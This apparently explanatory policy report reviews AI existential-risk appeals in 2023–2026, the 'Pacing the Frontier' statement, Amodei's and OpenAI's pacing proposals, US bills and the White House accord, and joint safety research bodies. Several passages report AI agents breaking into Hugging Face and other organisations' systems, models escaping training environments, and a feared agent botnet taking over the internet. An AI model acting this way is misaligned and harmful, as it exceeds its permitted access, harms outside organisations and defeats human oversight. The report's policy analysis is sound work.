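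Warnings also have a modest effect on the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group read none. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and by 0.25 in another, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. The experiments did not show how long the effect lasted.

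A live event changed some people's views more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. The estimates of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject changed by 12 points on average. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

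This is weak evidence about the wider public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was already far more worried than most people. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

People who agree with a warning may also be unwilling to act on it. In July 2023, pollsters read the text of the extinction statement to 1,001 American voters, and 70 percent agreed with it. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern.

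Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst. The method shows only which messages people prefer, not whether any of them would lead someone to sign a petition. The researchers work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, and the results support the strategy they recommend. Their search data are consistent with the results, though. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

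When the public does not rank a subject highly, officials and lobbyists have more freedom to set policy on it. This fits the British case, in which a prime minister took up the extinction statement without much pressure from voters. A new prime minister or president can also drop the subject without losing much public support.

### Do these letters distract from present harms?

Critics made this objection as soon as the pause letter appeared. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that others objected because some of its supporters believed in longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a top moral priority. *Big bang, low bar* discusses at length an editorial in the journal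 *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the objection and found little support for it. Participants who read about threats to humanity still worried more about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about those threats. In one experiment they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared in a larger experiment with 4,800 people.

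These experiments do not settle how appeals affect budgets, because a small institute has more trouble studying two problems at once than the public has worrying about both. Events in Britain give a partial answer. Clifford told MPs that AISI had presented work on bias at the Bletchley summit, including an example of a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. The institute dropped bias research only in 2025, under a different government. The evidence does not show that the letters reduced funding for bias research, though other ministers might have spent more on present harms in 2023 if nobody had published them.

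### Are they advertisements?

A company that says its product could threaten humanity implies that the product is very powerful, which may impress investors. The company may also hope for rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

This objection applies to some of the appeals more than others. Complying with the pause letter would have required a large sacrifice from the leading developers, and their chief executives did not sign it. Musk did sign, and a pause would have given his new company time to catch up. The extinction statement committed its signatories to nothing. TIME reported that a few weeks later, the same three companies whose heads had signed it refused to give the British government their models' parameters for testing. They had a reasonable concern that a stolen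 copy could be dangerous as well as expensive. Officials later conceded privately that they should not have asked.

Many of the scientists who signed had no AI product to sell, and a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. Amodei also has a reason unrelated to profit for having opposed a pause. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their misbehaviour, so the extra time would have been wasted. Still, a government would be wise to give more weight to companies' commitments to act than to the public statements they sign.

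### Do they lose force through repetition?

If people hear the same warning every year and nothing terrible happens, they may stop listening. Search interest was low from the start, so the low figures do not show a decline. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the share of people worried about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60 percent in various polls. None of the experiments compared people's reactions to a first letter with their reactions to a fourth.

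Later appeals can also add to earlier ones. In 2024, leading researchers called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a request precise enough for a government to check. In the summer of 2026, many of the people who signed an appeal for a slowdown worked for the companies that would have to slow down.

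## Did the 2026 appeals from inside AI companies change policy?

The 2026 appeals won some public support in Congress and probably influenced a few bills, but by early December none of those bills had become law.

Most of the appeals came from people who build AI systems. The extinction statement that company heads signed in 2023 was one sentence long and committed them to nothing. In 2026 more than a thousand employees, including chief scientists, asked a government for help with pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability advances so that safety work can keep up.

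Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause development on 4 June, the first frontier developer to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that within a week Amodei was arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

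### The July statement

The employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the employees asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

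The website listed 1,171 signatories within about a day. The count was above 1,200 on 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and above 1,300 by 4 August. Company leaders were involved as well as staff. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several Anthropic co-founders and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

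The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

Most of what the signatories requested is research, although they did not list the tools they had in mind. Limiting AI progress requires a way to measure it, a way to check that every company complies, and someone with the authority to set the limit. The first two are unsolved technical problems. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that companies should start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

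### Amodei's two essays

Amodei went further in his September essay, arguing that companies should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

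His plan had three steps. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted to spend the extra time, perhaps a year or two, largely on research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists alignment, interpretability, more thorough testing and better-run operations among the uses he had in mind.

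On 30 November Amodei followed this with an outline for American legislation. The fullest summary is in the Spanish-language Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The law would apply only to frontier developers and would have five parts:

1. Companies would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
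2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company with a much more capable new model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
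5. Regulators would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The fourth part would affect research most directly, because it exempts safety work. During the waiting period, a company could use its new model to study alignment but not to design a successor. The distinction is unclear, so someone would have to decide which category each experiment belongs to.

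The fifth part depends on unfinished research. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and suggests that a qualified agency such as the US AI center could set them. That center has little money and no permanent head.

Amodei also said Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to add more than 100 others, including some who led capability work. He calls these voluntary measures experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them. Still, no government has responded to the appeals by ordering as large a change in a developer's research priorities.

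### Leave, or agree on a limit

Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026) instead urged safety-minded staff to quit. Because he was appealing to individuals, how many safety researchers left and where they went would be a better test of whether the appeal worked than legislation. A public institute that hired them would gain expertise it badly needs, but the researchers would lose their everyday access to unreleased models.

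On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead called for common limits on capability that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone he suggested was a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

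On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this by proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. These limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman wrote they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

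OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Take a passage of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), and let *p* be the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all *N* tokens).

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one eighth, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. If a better model gives each one a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4.

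A model's perplexity score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so companies would need a common test to compare scores. Pachocki admitted that comparisons between companies are difficult and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has promised to publish its scores, but it calculates them with internal code that outsiders can't check.

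Pachocki's idea could change the economics of safety research, because a company that could not build a more capable model until somebody invented a better monitor would have a strong commercial reason to pay for that invention, even if most of the benefit went to others. The company would also have a reason to declare the monitor good enough too early. The proposal does not specify who would verify that claim or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. OpenAI relies on an agreement between developers to settle such questions, while Amodei wants a law.

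### What Congress did

Congress was already working on frontier AI before the July statement. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a 269-page draft bill on 4 June. On 23 July its safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Saxena. The act would require developers to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. It would also let the Commerce Secretary order a company to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

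The first clear response to the appeal came on 4 August, when Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it by name. In his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he also cited the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had escaped their training environments. The bill he introduced in November would not develop tools for pacing. Its 30-day government review resembles the access period in President Trump's June executive order more than anything in the appeal.

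In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency could protect the public. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. His post got 165 million views, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column hostile to his cause. Legislators seldom draft a bill like this in a few days, so Coxon more likely affected its timing and publicity than its contents.

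Two announcements followed on 19 November, after the midterm elections. The first introduced a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, an informal group that plans to promote bipartisan bills and brief other members when an AI system malfunctions. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

The second was an outline of the SAFE AI Act by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. They want safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and they would let states adopt stricter rules. By then Trahan was also revising the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build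 new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes.

More bills may come in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects opportunities for bipartisan agreement, but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain because Trump will still be president.

### The White House accord

The White House had already responded on 29 September, when Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers: technical controls, an internal team, an outside evaluator and a board committee. The technical controls are the most specific. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. The other three layers are meant to check that these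 controls work and that someone fixes any problems.

None of the layers limits how fast a company may proceed. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories agreed it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described it more modestly as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). Senator Mark Warner said Trump was not serious about the risks. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

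The Trump administration has a reasonable case for letting AI companies police themselves. Trump regards AI as a contest with China that will probably have a single winner, so he sees any delay as a strategic risk. David Sacks, who chairs his council of science advisers, argues that companies don't need a regulator to make them careful, because they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. Sacks also fears that requiring government approval would leave models waiting in a queue. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compares this to waiting at the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences.

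The accord also took less time than legislation. Six companies, several of them bitter rivals, accepted the same four layers while Congress was still rewriting its bills. A voluntary agreement is easier to revise than a law, which matters when nobody yet knows which tests work.

The accord's weakness is that it has no penalties for companies that don't comply. It also leaves open who chooses the auditors. Amodei objects that a single careless developer could endanger everyone, however well the others behaved. Lawsuits can compensate for some harms, but only after they occur. Europe will soon provide evidence on this argument, because its strict product liability rules start to apply on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

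### A hotline with China, but what about the tools?

The July signatories wanted an international effort. The nearest thing to one is a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which the White House took steps to establish during a Chinese state visit in September. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. If an AI system got out of control in one country, the hotline could help that country's government warn the other. It would not measure AI progress or show that either side was keeping to a limit.

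His September essay probably did not lead to the hotline, since officials usually negotiate the results of a state visit well in advance. The July statement could have contributed, but only the two governments' internal records could show whether it did.

Funding would be the most direct sign that a government had accepted the July request for pacing tools. The accord provides none, and neither the caucus's announcement nor the published summaries of the main bills mention a budget for the tools, although they would cost far less than most of the other ideas under discussion. Some existing research could help. For example, the NSF and DARPA programme on AI control could produce better ways to verify what a model is doing, but the agencies described it in June, before the statement. An agency could also be paying for work on pacing out of its general budget without labelling it as such.

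### The break-ins, the voters or the letters?

The appeals may not explain everything that followed them. On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic later reported that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. These incidents appear in all of the main official responses, as the table shows.

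| Official response | Possible trace of the appeals | Trace of incidents or voters |
|---|---|---|
| Gottheimer's endorsement, 4 August | Names the July statement | Names the OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| White House accord, 29 September | Outside evaluators, which Amodei had just proposed | A clause on unintended hacking |
| House caucus, 19 November | None in the published reasons | The July breach, and polls on AI as an election issue |
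| SAFE AI Act outline, 19 November | Beyer cites "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" | Jacobs and Beyer cite incidents |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Audits for recursive self-improvement | Wider reporting of incidents |

The evidence that the appeals influenced policy is weaker. The FRONTIER Act already included outside review before Amodei's September essay, so the White House could have got the idea elsewhere. Beyer's experts may include people who had no part in the 2026 appeals. Trahan's changes are more suggestive, because the July signatories were mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, and the break-ins were not an example of it. But Anthropic had published research on the subject in June, and other legislators were proposing rules for it by the autumn.

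The effects of the incidents and the appeals are also hard to separate because the incidents helped cause the appeals. Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for changing his mind, so he might not have written his essay without it. But legislators might have treated the break-in as an ordinary security failure if people like Amodei had not explained it, so both could have been necessary.

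Voters also gave politicians a reason to act. In one exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. Some of the 56 percent may have been angry about electricity bills and had no opinion on whether AI should design its own successors. The FRONTIER Act and Gottheimer's endorsement both came months before the election, though politicians could already read the polls.

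Dated drafts would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If Trahan's staff wrote the clause on recursive self-improvement before 28 July, the statement could not have prompted it. If they added it after meeting with signatories, that would be strong evidence of influence. Records of Altman's conversations at the White House could show whether officials changed the accord because of what he told them.

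Comparisons would help separate the remaining possible causes. If support for safety bills grew as much among members with safe seats as among those in close races, the election would be a weaker explanation. Polls would have to be almost daily to distinguish the effect of the 21 July disclosure from that of the statement a week later. Other countries offer a rougher test, since the signatories addressed only the US government but news of the break-ins spread worldwide. Britain increased AISI's funding in October although the July appeal was not addressed to it, which suggests that incidents can change policy on their own.

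On present evidence, the incidents were probably the main reason for Congress's new attention. The appeals mattered more for one subject, the automation of AI research. They also made it harder to dismiss the worriers as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

### Is pacing a bid for regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. In October 2025, long before the essays, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it through "fear-mongering". On 13 September 2026 he replied to Amodei and Altman in a long post, which Townhall reprinted in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

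He mainly argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they can simply slow down if their unreleased models frighten them, and he would support that decision. He objected to their asking for a new approval system, relief from antitrust law and the power to have their favourite evaluators inspect weaker competitors. He also said that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

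The economic argument behind the charge is sound, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a set of rules cost every developer $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 60%. *Anthropic Armageddon*, in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar point about a ten-person startup. Amodei's plan avoids the worst of this by exempting smaller companies. A company would take on the burden when it caught up with the leaders, which is also when it would start to threaten them.

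Antitrust law is a harder problem for both sides. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it, so Amodei wants the US government to mediate their discussions, or at least enable them. Townhall's columnist treats this as an admission that Amodei wants a cartel. But Sacks told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He did not explain how they could agree without raising the legal problem he dismissed.

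The companies have slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has delayed its next model. They reply to Sacks that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage and that they can't tell whether rivals are doing the same. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a "real competitive cost" from its pause.

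Amodei answers some of the criticism in his November essay. In September he had not mentioned product liability, so readers could easily suspect that he wanted federal approval to protect against lawsuits. He now says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. A company seeking regulatory capture would normally want the opposite on both points. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with them but worries that any developer, including Anthropic, could too easily game the proposed risk assessments.

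The criticism of METR is partly right about the small social world of AI safety, where the same donors support many organisations. It fits METR's conduct less well, because METR publicly faulted two of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026.

### Warnings before a stock offering

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essays. Basu reported that a leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that the technology could pose existential risks to humanity. Townhall's columnist argued that for companies that have never made an annual profit, rules that keep out competitors are the cheapest advantage available.

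The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies have to warn investors about serious risks, so the passage in the prospectus is not good evidence of either sincerity or hype. A slowdown would also delay the products that investors are paying for. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime.

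A better test is which company the proposed rules would hurt. The waiting period would most hurt a developer that relies heavily on its newest models for research, and METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic is such a developer. A rival with weaker models would lose less. But a company that is ahead might accept that loss if the rules also made it harder for others to overtake it, so the exact thresholds and the length of the wait will matter more than anyone's stated motives.

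So far, few have backed Amodei on those details. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The complaint in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) is that he asks for too little. Casar responded the same night by promoting his own bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

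## What joint research bodies have been proposed, and could they work?

Companies, governments and donors have set up several joint bodies for AI safety research, which do useful work within narrow limits. The most ambitious proposal, an international laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre CERN, has a detailed plan but no treaty and only a tiny fraction of the money it would need.

### Four types of joint body

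The proposals differ mainly in who would take part. Governments could build a laboratory together, companies could form a consortium, public institutes could coordinate their testing, or a donor could fund an independent nonprofit. The table describes a leading example of each. All exist except the CERN for AI, the proposed joint government laboratory.

| | CERN for AI | Frontier Model Forum | International network of institutes | Resolution |
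|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Laboratory shared by governments | Consortium of companies | Network of public bodies | Independent nonprofit |
| Members | EU and neighbouring EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Six American companies by 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Researchers from AISI and the nonprofit Timaeus, among others |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | Members' contributions, and a fund of just over $10 million for outside research | Each institute pays for its own work | Up to $160 million from one donor |
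| Computing | Data centres costing about €25 billion of the total | Each company's own | Each institute's own | Enough for small and medium experiments |
| Who sets the agenda | The laboratory's leaders, within a strategy that governments approve | The companies | The institutes together | Research directors under a chief scientist |
| Who gets the results | Everyone, licensed companies or only the laboratory, depending on the danger | The public for some, members only for others | The public, for the main findings | The public by default, after a check for misuse |

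### A CERN for AI

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out how to organise one.

The proposed laboratory would do safety research on interpretability and reliability, but it would also build advanced general-purpose models, develop applications and design hardware. Part of its purpose is to make Europe more competitive.

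A programme director would have three months to refine a research plan and defend it before independent experts. An approved programme would last five to seven years. Universities and companies across Europe would do most of the less sensitive work, while the laboratory's own teams, often working in secure buildings, would handle research that an attacker could misuse.

Each member country would have one political representative on the board. The board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions about building and releasing larger models, but would stay out of daily management. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board and audit the laboratory. Companies could give advice but not vote.

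The laboratory would normally let anyone download its models. If a model were too dangerous for that, vetted companies could license its parameters in return for funding. The most dangerous models would stay on the laboratory's own servers, and customers could use them only by sending requests. Companies that helped fund a programme might get part of the intellectual property. In a later article, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations suggested giving members shares that would pay dividends when the laboratory sold its models.

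The Commission has so far chosen something much smaller, a virtual institute called RAISE (the Resource for AI Science in Europe). It was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, RAISE links existing facilities instead of building a central one, and its core is a €107 million series of grant calls. That is about one three-hundredth of what Petropoulos and colleagues asked for, and RAISE also has to help biologists, climate scientists and others use AI in their work.

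### Is CERN a good model?

Twelve European countries founded CERN by binding treaty in 1954 because none of them could match American or Soviet physics alone. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, credits the treaty with letting CERN grow from a modest facility into the world's leading particle physics laboratory. A treaty makes it harder for a newly elected government to cancel its country's share of the funding.

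CERN had 25 member states by 2025. Each pays according to its national income, sends two delegates to the governing council and has one vote there. *AI relevant regulation CERN*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that half of CERN's budget goes back to member states through contracts with their companies. Scientists from non-member countries can also use the facilities.

An AI laboratory could copy CERN's stable funding and shared control, but other features would be harder to reproduce. Physicists came to CERN because it had machines that no company owned or wanted. AI companies already have the largest computers in their field, and they pay researchers salaries that a public laboratory could not easily match. At €10 billion to €12 billion a year, the European plan would cost roughly eight times CERN's annual budget. Much of that money would probably go to American chip makers,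 so members would get less of it back than CERN's members do.

CERN's treaty also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory that studies how AI could help attackers can't promise the same. Politics can disrupt even open physics research, as it did when CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, likes the idea of an international laboratory, but argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that suits both companies and countries. Petropoulos and colleagues have since supplied much of the detail for European governments. They offer much less to the American developers that have the most capable models. Without those developers, the laboratory would be a competitor trying to catch up.

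Other designs assume more political agreement than exists today. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy of the Centre for International Governance Innovation designed a joint laboratory for a world in which countries have accepted ambitious coordination on AI, according to PYMNTS's summary of their paper. The policy institute Chatham House says a CERN-like body for safety research would need its own computers, as well as staff to manage relations with companies and governments.

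*A CERN for AI is a distraction* rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. It proposes that countries instead agree on red lines in a treaty and then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a good objection to spending €30 billion on a laboratory before anyone has agreed to use its results, but a weaker one to research in general, because inspectors would need methods that don't exist yet.

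### What companies do together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on testing and risk management. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models.

The forum's AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers. The four founding companies and several philanthropists started it in October 2023 with just over $10 million, a useful sum for universities but a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model.

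In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Neither had to reveal its models' parameters or how it had trained them.

Both companies published their results in August, and neither found its own models better on every measure. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more but also made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. But it judged OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons step by step before answering, to be at least as well aligned as its own.

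Cross-testing is cheap, and a rival's tests may catch problems that a company's own tests miss. But this exercise covered models already on sale, so it could not delay a release, and the companies decided what to test and publish. They also remained commercial rivals. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, saying that OpenAI staff had broken the terms of service, but it continued to allow access for safety tests.

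By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks and were reportedly working on an industry standards organisation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told his staff that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

Public money could make a consortium more ambitious. The Alignment Project pools public and company money, but UK AISI runs it. A consortium run by the companies would look more like Sematech, which 14 American chip makers formed in 1987 when Japanese competitors were overtaking them. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half of Sematech's budget, until 1996.

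Sematech's members did not want to share their best manufacturing methods with one another, so the consortium shifted to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. The nearest equivalent in AI safety would be software for testing and monitoring models, which every developer needs but does not depend on for its profits.

### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the United Kingdom coordinates.

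American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first joint test, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up facts about a text it had been given. Because the model's weights were open, the institutes didn't need a company's permission to test it.

A 2025 exercise covered AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The institutes mainly wanted to compare their methods rather than rank the models. Methods matter because two institutes can reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one lets an agent try a task once and the other lets it try ten times.

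The network is therefore good at something a single institute can't do. But it can't require a company to provide an unreleased model, and its members can't make one another act on a result. China was not a founding member, so the network does not connect the two countries whose companies build the most capable models.

### Resolution

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at AISI. He is now cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit for research on aligning superintelligence, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with him. Resolution's other founders include two members of AISI's alignment team and four researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

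Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the organisation's computing needs. The grant is larger than AISI's annual budget, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes it as the funder's largest AI safety grant.

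Before anyone trains a system, Resolution wants reasons to expect that it will be safe. It studies methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Researchers would try to prove that, with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

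It expects AI models to do much of the mathematics and experimental work, while people choose the problems and check for false progress. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, most visibly in Berkeley. The directors of its research areas will hire their own teams and choose their own directions, and all will report to Irving.

The founders could have joined a developer, which would have given them easier access to models and computing. They stayed independent partly because they might find that alignment is extremely difficult, and they think outsiders can say so more loudly. They also believe that the companies' safety teams have concentrated on too few approaches, mostly experimental ones.

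Resolution will still need the companies' newest models, which developers may refuse to share with an organisation that has weak security. Resolution argues that its size will help, since one large nonprofit can pay for good security once, while several small ones would each have to pay for their own.

A single donor can also change its mind, so Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources later. What it gained was partly lost by AISI. Resolution pays well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities, and it acknowledges that it may worsen a shortage of experienced researchers.

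### Which research can rivals share?

A nonprofit can publish its work and let everyone use it. Cooperation between hostile governments is harder, but it has happened. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of AI safety research by whether cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm.

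| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to a rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the checks cover only facts both sides know | Inspectors could learn about chips and security systems | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
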